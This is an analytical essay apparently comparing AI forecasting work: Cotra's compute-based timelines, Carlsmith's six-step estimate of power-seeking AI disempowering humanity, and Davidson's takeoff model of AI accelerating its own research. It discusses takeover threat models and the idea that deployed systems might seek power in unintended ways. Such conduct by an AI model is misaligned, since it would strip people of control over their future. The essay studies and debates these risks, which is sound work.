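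We still can't tell from that whether the model or Kokotajlo's intuition came first. He could see the resulting date while he was choosing the parameters, and he was recalling the episode about five years later. His estimates from 2018 imply a median of roughly 2070, so his view did change a lot at some point. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 both came out between those estimates and Cotra's draft, which she posted only about three months after GPT-3. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet that autumn therefore had another good, recent reason to expect AI sooner.

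It is also somewhat unclear how much of Cotra's model Kokotajlo used. One critic says his main improvement was to throw out the biology and put in his own estimate of the requirement. That leaves the idea of comparing a requirement with a supply and estimating each separately. He took less from the model than he suggests, but what he took could still have changed his mind.

I would guess both men are partly right, because a person can have firm intuitions about the inputs without knowing what date they imply. Kokotajlo may well have had a feeling about how much larger than GPT-3 an AI would need to be, put it into the spreadsheet, and got an earlier date than he had expected. In that case, his parameters came from intuition, but the model changed his view of the date. A saved copy of his first run would help settle the question.

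### Did the forecast guide grants?

Yudkowsky's larger complaint was that long timelines and low estimates of risk controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He based this partly on conversations in which he recalls its staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative, and that his own institute should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views. He wanted anyone who disagreed to show that views favouring shorter timelines had directed substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had publicly promoted them. Showing that people at the organisation had discussed such views wouldn't be enough.

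Several people with knowledge of the organisation replied. One wrote that many staff had expected AGI in less than 30 years and put the risk of ruin above 10%, and thought most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios. Another, who had helped build Davidson's takeoff model, said its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. A third remembered a confidential talk in 2018 where people close to Open Philanthropy wanted to take short timelines seriously but worried that saying so openly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger.

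Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He thought that funders who regard disaster as distant and unlikely tend to pay for papers written just in case, and that such papers often do harm. He also said that when Open Philanthropy held a contest inviting people to challenge its views on AI, all the prize money went to entries that argued for longer timelines and lower risk.

Cotra's interview with Filan is better evidence than most of this because it predates the argument by four years. She said the most important question for Open Philanthropy was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. The organisation was already working on that assumption before she wrote her report, and the report supported it. If she had found no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive in the next 30 years, the organisation would have talked less about AI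 and moved towards work that takes a generation to show results, such as programmes for high school students. So the model could have changed the grants, but it confirmed the existing plan.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, but this didn't change the budget much either. She wrote that, in theory, the update favoured AI over areas such as biological risk. In practice, Open Philanthropy already wanted to fund more AI work than it had the capacity to find and evaluate. She expected the biggest effect to be that she would express more urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety.

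All this makes it unlikely that the 2050 median reduced total spending on AI by much. It has less bearing on Yudkowsky's narrower complaint about who got the money. Staff with a median of 2035 might have chosen different projects with the same budget, but nobody in the exchange identified a grant decision that would have changed.

### Checking the inputs

Crox checked Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts against Epoch's figures in 2025 and, according to Astral Codex Ten, found that both had been close on how quickly companies would increase spending and how quickly computation would get cheaper. Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar training runs in 2025, while superforecasters (people with strong records at general forecasting) still expected in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost only about $35 million. Cotra and Davidson made a modest error in ignoring that training runs were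 getting longer, and a serious one in putting algorithmic progress at about 30% a year rather than 200%.

The simplified case shows how much each error matters. If total growth is 3.6-fold and algorithms contribute a factor of 1.3, computing power must contribute a factor of about 2.8.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
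| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Algorithms account for most of the ten-year error. Their share is more than eight years if one corrects them first, and a little over six if one corrects computing power first.

Part of that error was a judgement call. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. In the simplified case, this adjustment added nearly four years. Using the paper's figure as the starting point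 added about five more, because matching AlexNet was an easy task and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard ones.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. But when Filan asked her in 2021 which parameters mattered most, she named the brain's computing power and then the horizon length. Almost all the criticism she had received by then was about how she weighted the six comparisons. The biology, the strangest part of the model, seems to have taken up most of the attention. The blogger Nostalgebraist was a partial exception. He mainly objected that the model simply assumed computation would keep getting cheaper, but he added, almost in passing, that her forecast of algorithmic progress deserved even less trust.

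The corrected date of about 2030 also depends partly on judgement, although Astral Codex Ten attributes it simply to Epoch's numbers. By his own account, Crox started from a version of Davidson's model that gave 2040, and the new growth rates brought that forward only to late 2034. He then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The two changes together gave late 2028, and his average across several scenarios, some with a slowdown, was 2030. Crox called the automation estimate the more debatable change, and he estimated that it accounted for about half of the shift.

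Cotra's 2022 revision moved in the right direction, but none of her seven reasons for it was that algorithms were already improving much faster than she had assumed. A reader asked her about newer data that suggested they were. Kokotajlo's worry that the requirement would fall faster than projected now looks justified. His other claim, that it had been too high to begin with, is harder to check because it depends on guesses like Crox's. His date has held up much better than hers. In August 2026 he gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that by November the whole group thought 2027 likely.

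In his 2026 verdict, Scott Alexander also defended the biological anchors. He thought the strange comparisons hadn't done much harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and left the average near the most plausible one. He also argued that differences between horizons matter little compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. That second argument seems wrong to me, because the short and long horizons in Cotra's table are seven orders of magnitude apart, which makes a difference of almost 13 years at her growth rate and about seven years at Epoch's.

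A critic on LessWrong also objected to the idea that the errors cancelled out. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution comparison came from nematode worms, which the critic took as evidence that the reasoning was disconnected from its subject. Averaging removes random errors, but it can't fix estimates from a process that doesn't work. Alexander acknowledged that the accurate average might have been luck.

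They also disagree about Yudkowsky, who had expected some new approach to AI to overturn the calculation. Alexander thinks that hasn't happened, though he credits Yudkowsky with seeing that timelines would be shorter if either a new approach arrived or the existing one succeeded quickly. The critic replies that something like it did happen around 2024, when developers began to let AI use much more computation while answering a question. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If this is right, some recent progress came from a source that Cotra's model didn't measure, so comparing the model's dates with reality tests it less directly than Crox's comparison suggests.

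In 2017, eight people, many of them staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew curves to show when they expected AGI. One participant, who still had the curves in 2025, reported that the medians ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. That middle forecast was about 16 years earlier than the median of Cotra's 169-page report, and it now looks closer to the truth. But the group was small, and people are more likely to bring up old forecasts that turned out well.

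## Carlsmith's risk estimate: can a product of guesses be trusted?

In April 2021, seven months after Cotra posted her draft, her colleague Joseph Carlsmith finished a model of the risk from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and ruin its future by doing so, though he soon came to think this estimate was too low.

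Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
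| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
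| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is right, and Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six steps. He based the 65% for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research. He expected strong incentives because many tasks seem to require planning, though collections of narrow systems might do the work instead. He gave alignment difficulty only 40%, partly because a system has to be safe only in the situations it encounters, and partly because he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them.

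Carlsmith thought that if dangerous but tempting systems existed, the less responsible developers would probably use them and pressure others to follow. But a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and people might still regain control after that. He hadn't thought very much about his 95% estimate.

Small disagreements about the steps compound quickly. Raising each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by a tenth of its value, with the 95% capped at 100%, increases his estimate by about 70%, to 8.7%. Lowering all six by a tenth reduces it to 2.7%. Hardly anyone can tell whether a guess should be 40% or 44%, so the total is uncertain by a factor of about three even if people have no important disagreements. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His best estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending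 on his mood.

### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gave no new probabilities for the steps, but he explained the increase a year later in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He recalls noticing what his numbers implied fairly soon after he released the report. If the total risk was 5% and there was a 65% chance that anyone could build such systems, then the risk once people could build them was about 8%. He would have to look at machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion and feel about 92% sure that things would be fine. He expected to be much more scared than that.

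The reasoning relies on a rule of probability that the probability a person gives a risk now should equal the average of the probabilities they might give it later, weighted by how likely each one is. They can still think they will probably become more worried, as long as a smaller chance of becoming much less worried balances it. But someone who puts a risk at 5% should think there is at most a 50% chance that they will ever put it at 10%.

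Carlsmith acknowledges that fear isn't always informative. People with a phobia of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now because of that. He chose to trust his future self about AI because he will have seen more evidence by then, and he called this a judgement call. That trust gave him a reason to think 8% was too low, but it doesn't determine how much higher the figure should be.

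So Carlsmith trusted his judgement over the model's output. The model still helped, because he could only find the conflict by dividing the total by the probability of one step, and someone with only a single 5% estimate might never have noticed it. There is less reason to think that building the model changed his mind in 2021. He describes his earlier attitude as a feeling rather than a number, saying he took the argument seriously but had trouble imagining that it was real. He also wrote the explanation after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made him more worried, so hindsight may have affected it.

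His critics may have influenced him too. In replies to one critic, Carlsmith said he had been thinking about changing the disempowerment step, because in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it is more likely to go on to take over. Doubling that step's probability to 80% would by itself raise his total to 10.3%.

### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

That critic was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) accused Carlsmith of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities, so their guesses stay fairly close to 50%. Six such guesses multiply to about 1.6%, and three to about 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald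 Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about a 2% chance.

The larger problem is that the steps often share a cause. As an invented example, suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. Each of six steps towards disaster has a 25% chance of happening in the competent world and a 75% chance in the incompetent one. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The true risk is 8.9%, almost all of it from the incompetent world.

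A forecaster who conditions properly gets the right answer from the same six steps. If the first step happens, the incompetent world becomes more likely, so the forecaster should assign 62.5% to the second step, 70% to the third, and between 73% and 75% to each of the rest. The six probabilities multiply to 8.9%. The method works, but it requires people to imagine that several disturbing things have already happened and to raise their later probabilities accordingly. Carlsmith warned in his report that this was hard.

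He tried to guard against the bias by also writing a version with three steps, which gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%. This offers little reassurance because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. He also restated the argument as a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but that comes from the same calculation. Soares wanted a list of things that must all go right. For illustration, he proposed a 50% chance of at least 20 years to prepare, a 75% chance that alignment is fairly easy and a 60% chance of a competent research culture. If survival requires all three, its probability is 22.5%.

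Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions, since people might get by with less time or a less competent research community. If the world had even a 50% chance of surviving when one or more of them failed, the total chance of survival would be about 61%. Listing conditions for survival can therefore exaggerate the danger, just as listing steps to disaster can understate it. Carlsmith thinks some arguments do have many parts, such as the case for being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks the skill is in dividing an argument where its uncertainties are actually separate.

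Yudkowsky has also mocked the report for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. A commenter replying to him pointed out that this misdescribes the step, which requires strong incentives to build a specific kind of system. The commenter put the step at 90% or 95% but still thought the report had committed the fallacy, because AI might take over even without those incentives. Changing 80% to 95% raises Carlsmith's total only to 6.1%, so this step can't explain much of the disagreement.

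Having many steps doesn't guarantee a low answer either. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes an estimate built from 11 claims that came to about 37.5%. If each claim had been as likely as a coin toss, the result would have been 0.05%. The blogger thought 37.5% was far too high and, adjusting in the opposite direction from Carlsmith, cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and for factors the model left out. A year later the figure was 17.42%, partly because the blogger had changed some of the probabilities for the 11 claims.

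Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that intuition overstates the risk, because a proper treatment of uncertainty makes low-risk worlds more likely than people believed. The invented example can produce a similar effect. If each step's true probability is 25% or 75%, independently of the others, the average risk is still 1.6%, but in about two-thirds of cases the risk is 0.7% or less. A few very dangerous combinations pull the average up. This matters for anyone asking what sort of world we probably live in, but it doesn't lower the average risk. If the steps share a cause, the average is higher than the simple product.

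### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report, and twelve let it publish their comments. Their totals ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), with a median a little under 3%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the same steps, first alone and later while challenging one another's views. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that their median total was 1%.

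| | Thorstad | Aschenbrenner | Superforecasters | Carlsmith (2021) | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility | 75% | 25% | 80% | 65% | 65% | 77% |
| Incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 20% | 5% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
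| Catastrophe | 98% | 50% | 40% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the steps | 0.00002% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 5% | 30% | 44% |
| Total given | 0.00002% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 30% | 65% |

The same six steps led to totals that differ by a factor of millions, so the format doesn't determine the answer. Thorstad's total differs from the others mostly because of his estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. With Carlsmith's figures for those two steps, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, but they thought a trillion-dollar failure was much less likely to end in humanity losing power.

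There is some sign of the bias Soares described. Kokotajlo, who raised the same objection, gave a total well above the product of his own steps. The superforecasters' total was five times the product of their steps, although the medians for separate steps needn't multiply to the median total. Soares also tested himself. His estimates for three steps multiplied to 77%, and when he quickly estimated all six, he got a lower product, 69%, as he had guessed he would.

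Lifland also objected that the framing led readers to ask whether a particular set of AI systems would take over, when the harder task is to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that could. Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach such a state, but thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions.

Few people have said that working through the steps changed their view, and the recorded changes are small. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then raised this to about 4% after deciding he had underestimated high-impact failures. This revision doesn't show what he believed before reading the report. One reader of Soares's comments found them "more clarifying than updating", with a couple of exceptions. A commenter on the later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's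 past AI beliefs* remembered thinking the low estimate "silly at the time".

Carlsmith moved "somewhat" towards the superforecasters, who made him a little more sceptical of his own reasoning. He didn't move further because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record on such long-range questions is less proven, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. Other people's overall estimates influenced him more than anything in the six-step model.

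### Which steps look different now

Later developments have changed the feasibility step most. Even before METR's November findings about Anthropic, Kokotajlo gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. If that date is four decades too early, such an AI would still arrive by Carlsmith's deadline. The probability of strong incentives also looks much higher than 80%. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* noted that by December 2025, Anthropic's official prediction was a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027. Companies could still find that some other design works better than the planning, power-aware systems Carlsmith described, but developers are openly trying to build AI with comparable abilities.

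If both steps were certain and the other four kept their 2021 values, the product would be 9.9%. Faster progress alone could nearly double Carlsmith's original estimate, even if no one thought AI was harder to control than he did. He gave a different reason for going above 10%, so someone who accepts both his reason and the news of faster progress should probably have an even higher estimate.

How difficult alignment will be is still an open question, and it is close to what Carlsmith now works on. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Whether high-impact failures will occur is also unresolved. No AI system has done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, but that is weak evidence about systems much more capable than today's.

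Whether such a failure leads to disempowerment depends heavily on how people would respond. Soares doubts they would get the chance, because he thinks few systems could do that much damage but not kill everyone. He also noted that Covid-19 cost about ten trillion dollars, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but countered that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and set nuclear power back a long way. Carlsmith puts the chance that losing power would be a catastrophe at 95%, while the superforecasters put it at 40%. He regards this as largely a question of ethics, so better forecasts of AI progress won't close the gap.

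## Davidson's takeoff model: did the feedback loop justify a new view?

Carlsmith took the pace of AI progress as an input to his risk estimate. Davidson tried to model that pace, especially how much AI would speed up its own development. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he gave even odds that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it. He also wrote that he had changed his mind about bottlenecks and the likelihood of AGI by 2060.

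### From research spending to takeoff

Davidson kept Cotra's idea that a large enough training run will produce AGI. His median requirement was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times her figure for transformative AI, because he thought AGI was harder to build. In his model, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and ends when it could automate 100%. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating the tasks and could finish the engineering within a year.

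This measures what AI could do, which may be far more than what people use it for. Davidson expected that, if AI was safe, deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers. He thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added even $3 trillion a year to the economy.

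The length of takeoff is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need to train the 100% AI than the 20% AI. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP, but he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

His evidence for the size of the gap was weak and inconsistent. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, and a very speculative extrapolation from this suggests a gap of only 10- to 100-fold. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about 100,000-fold. He also pointed out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. If AI progress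 is like that, the gap could be very large.

The speed of takeoff depends on how quickly algorithms improve and how quickly the computation a dollar buys and spending on the largest training run grow. Cotra had mostly extended past trends in all three. In Davidson's model, progress in hardware and algorithms depends on research spending, with diminishing returns. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had doubled computation per dollar about five times, while each doubling of cumulative spending on algorithms research had produced about 1.25 doublings in efficiency. With a constant budget, cumulative spending takes longer to double each time (ten years, say, then twenty, then forty), so progress slows unless the budget keeps rising. Davidson assumed that spending would rise faster after a "wake-up", when AI could do about 6% of tasks and investors saw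 its potential.

AI then starts doing some of the research. If it automates half of the tasks, people can move to the other half, which doubles the effort on each remaining task, so output at least doubles. Output can rise further because developers can run huge numbers of AIs on the automated tasks, but the human tasks limit how much this helps. Davidson represented that limit with a parameter called rho. At a rho of 0, output has no ceiling, and the ceiling gets lower as rho becomes more negative. He chose −0.5, based on loosely related economic evidence.

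When AI automates a share *f* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *f*). With rho at −0.5, it rises by at most the cube of that factor. Automating 20% of research therefore makes it 1.25 to about 2 times as productive, and automating half makes it 2 to 8 times as productive.

Open Philanthropy published the results of several versions of the calculation, which show how much the feedback loop matters:

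| Version | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| Simple calculation without AI help | 8 years |
| Full model without AI help | 12 years |
| Full model with AI help | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied parameters | 3 years |

AI's help with research cut takeoff from twelve years to five. The last row comes from a Monte Carlo simulation by Epoch AI, which coded the model and released it as a website. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this work. The simulation's median is lower partly because runs in which AGI is easy to train can't also have a very large gap, and partly because in some runs AI research is easier to automate than other work.

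Davidson adjusted these results to get his own probabilities. The simulation gave roughly a 15% chance of a takeoff in under a year, and he added about ten percentage points for sudden jumps in ability that the model couldn't represent. He also reported the probabilities he would hold if AGI needed only about 10^31 FLOP. All the figures are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

| Takeoff takes less than | If AGI needs about 10^36 FLOP | If AGI needs about 10^31 FLOP |
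| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

A lower requirement leaves less room for a large gap. Companies would also reach the gap while each training run still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could speed up by using more of them. But if the requirement stays fixed, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because earlier systems have helped less. In Davidson's model runs, shortening takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

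### What Davidson changed his mind about

Davidson used to worry more that the last 10% of tasks would hold back an AI that could do the other 90%, a concern familiar from economists' growth models. He came to think that such an AI would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that "it won't be too long before AI can perform 100%". His formula supports this. Even with the tightest possible bottleneck, automating 90% of research makes it ten times as productive, because ten times as many people can work on the remaining 10%.

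The tenfold gain depends on people being able to switch tasks. snewman, a software engineer best known for the program that became Google Docs, took a more cautious view than Davidson in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* and the discussion around it. snewman suggested that the remaining tasks might be the most sophisticated ones, which only senior researchers can do. If only a fifth of the staff could do the last 10% of tasks, the gain would shrink from tenfold to twofold.

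Davidson's other recorded change was a higher probability of AGI by 2060, though he gave neither the old figure nor the new one. He reasoned that to avoid AGI by 2060, the world would also have to avoid building, before 2040, any AI good enough to bring AGI within the following two decades. That is a much lower bar than AGI itself. In his most demanding comparison, where AGI needs about 10^39 FLOP, Cotra's model gives 2062 and his gives 2050. (He lists the shift as eight years, so one of the three numbers must be wrong.)

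Davidson gave four reasons why his timelines were shorter than a few years earlier, and the effects of modelling can mostly be separated from those of news. Two reasons come from the model's structure. He estimated that help from early AI systems brought AGI about six years closer than in Cotra's model, and faster growth in spending about two years closer.

The third argument combines modelling with existing evidence. Companies that can almost train an AGI will have enough chips to run vast numbers of slightly weaker AIs, which could partly make up for being weaker by spending longer on each problem. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the AI 30 times larger. Davidson thought this effect could shorten his timeline by about five years.

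Only the fourth reason, faster progress in algorithms, was clearly new data. Davidson cited an analysis by Epoch and recent gains in language models such as Chinchilla. But he left this out of the model's main estimate. There he kept Cotra's cautious assumption that algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency every two and a half years. A faster rate would have brought AGI another two to five years closer. So the news about algorithms doesn't explain why the median output moved from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043 in his.

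This is one of the clearer cases of a model helping to change a belief, even though there is no dated earlier probability for comparison. It is less clear that Davidson needed to build the model. He credited Carl Shulman with introducing many of its core ideas, so a few conversations might have changed his mind without it.

### Readers who moved

Scott Alexander wrote about Davidson's work on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 as "penance for my previous mistake" of calling a gradual takeoff "slow". He now thought AI progress could be continuous but fast, just as a mountainside can be continuous but too steep to ski down. Davidson had made the same point about the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be continuous and probably slow.

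Alexander could have corrected this mistake with simple arithmetic. If effective compute grows smoothly by a factor of five each year, it crosses a 10,000-fold gap in less than six years. At a factor of 100, it takes two years. The model added reasons for expecting growth in that range. Alexander described a changed picture of takeoff but gave no probability from before or after the change, so it is unclear how far his forecast moved.

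The explosion disappeared when he assumed that adding researchers barely speeds up research. It also disappeared under the website's "conservative" settings. Putting the two parameters he most suspected back to their usual values didn't restore it, and he couldn't identify which of the others was responsible.

Alexander reported that Cotra had moved her median to 2040 partly because she found Davidson's work convincing. His account is second-hand, but it fits Cotra's own stated reasons. Davidson's report came out in January 2023, after her revision, so she must have seen a draft. She also credited Shulman, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from Davidson's model. If her 2040 median already allowed for AI speeding up research, it isn't independent support for Davidson's 2043.

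Other readers disagreed with Davidson's model in opposite directions. Kannegieter sent Davidson a review with five arguments for longer timelines, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it. A commenter who worked at OpenAI said in the discussion with snewman that, if anything, the model predicted too slow a takeoff. He or she expected AGI to make AI research about ten times faster at first, and soon 100 or 1,000 times faster.

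### The surge that came early

Davidson guessed that the wake-up would happen around 2034. Within months of the report, Alexander called this "way too conservative", and spending figures have since supported him. Davidson expected spending on the largest training run to grow about 2.6-fold a year at first after the wake-up. According to Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, it was already growing about 2.5-fold a year by 2025.

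Investors also seem to have started spending heavily before AI reached the 6% threshold. Crox's guess for late 2024 was only 2.5% of AI research tasks, and Davidson had expected those tasks to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Davidson was right that partly capable AI would attract a surge of investment, but he expected it nearly a decade too late.

An early rush may not make takeoff itself faster. Companies can keep devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run only until they run out of chips. Davidson thought that in 2023 this share could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, and that the room for growth would shrink to 10- to 100-fold by 2030. If companies use up that room before AI can do 20% of tasks, AGI comes sooner, but one source of a very fast takeoff is gone.

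Nobody can yet check how long takeoff lasts. The percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could do is hard to measure, as Davidson admits, and people may disagree for years about when it passed 20%. As a rough sign of that point, he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic in November 2026 is inside that range.

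If Davidson's guess is right and Anthropic is typical of the leading developers, takeoff has roughly begun and, on his median estimate, would end in late 2029. A guess and one company's partly redacted figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. But the speed-up also supports his change of mind about the last 10%, because AI is speeding up AI research before it can do all of it, which is the mechanism he relied on.

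### Four million years of research in a month

Davidson expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a year unless people deliberately slowed down. Alexander highlighted a calculation behind this forecast. About 20,000 good researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling took 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumed that diminishing returns would make a doubling 100 times harder by the time AGI arrived, so it would then take 4 million researcher-years.

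He then worked out how many AI researchers there would be. If a company trains AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months, its chips must do about 10^25 operations a second. Using a tenth of those chips to run AIs that each need 10^16 operations a second would give the company 100 million AIs, each as productive as a person. They would do 4 million researcher-years of work in 0.04 years, or about two weeks. Davidson wrote that the first doubling would take about a month.

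He didn't explain the difference alongside the calculation. The most likely reason is that he rounded cautiously, since he summarizes the first doubling elsewhere as taking "1 month or less", which is consistent with two weeks.

He may also have been allowing for researchers getting in each other's way. The full model includes a penalty for this, because ten researchers working for ten years achieve more than 100 working for one. The 100 million AIs outnumber the 20,000 human researchers by 5,000 to one. If useful effort is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.91, the doubling takes a month. If the power is 0.7, it takes six months. Both powers are illustrations, but they show that two weeks is close to a best case even if the other assumptions are right.

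### Could better software be enough?

After software efficiency first doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AIs. Whether the next doubling takes less time depends on the returns to research, which Davidson wrote as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, if AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, each doubling takes less time than the one before only if *r* is greater than 1.

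In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated *r* from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2017, researchers cut the compute needed to run a system of a given quality by a factor of 18, which implied an *r* of about 2.9. He lowered this to 1.1, partly because research effort may have grown faster than he had assumed and partly because few people had tried to make such systems efficient before 2012.

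He also worried that growing supplies of computing power had made the progress possible. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and throughout the period they had more and more chips to run them on. With a fixed supply, he thought, they might have made only half as much progress. A simplified calculation shows why that matters so much. It starts with a doubling that takes one month and assumes that *r* never changes:

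| Returns to research (*r*) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 | 36% shorter | 2.7 months |
| 1.45 (half of 2.9) | 19% shorter | 4.6 months |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 7.7 months |
| 0.55 (half of 1.1) | 76% longer | 32 years |

Halving the original estimate would delay the explosion by only two months, but halving the marked-down estimate would prevent it.

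Davidson recorded that when he considered only making existing AIs cheaper to run, he thought a self-sustaining acceleration was as likely as not. He raised this to about 85% after considering that better algorithms would also produce smarter AIs. Part of the evidence was a study of the board game Hex, in which an AI trained with ten times as much computation needed only a fifteenth as much computation to play equally well. He then lowered his estimate to about 65% to account for limited computing power, and thought any acceleration would most likely last for a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement. His beliefs did change while he built the model, but the largest change relied partly on evidence from a game far simpler than AI research.

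How long an acceleration lasts is even harder to estimate. Before allowing for limited chips, Davidson guessed that software might be twelve orders of magnitude short of its ultimate limits, and considered what would happen if *r* fell steadily to zero as it approached them. Progress would then speed up for six orders of magnitude if *r* started at 2, but for only two if *r* started at 1.2.

He returned to the question in 2025 at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, which he co-wrote there, argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after AI takes over AI research, even without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then put a 20% chance on more than ten years of AI progress happening within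 one year.

Davidson and Houlden's model has three main parameters: the initial speed-up from automating research, the returns to further research, and the distance to the limits of software. Effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count a thousandfold increase as three years of progress. By that measure, the acceleration Davidson had thought most likely in 2023 would equal two or three years of progress. The 2025 figure is for a more extreme outcome, so it doesn't show that he had become more confident. Davidson and Houlden also warn readers not to put much faith in the paper's specific numbers.

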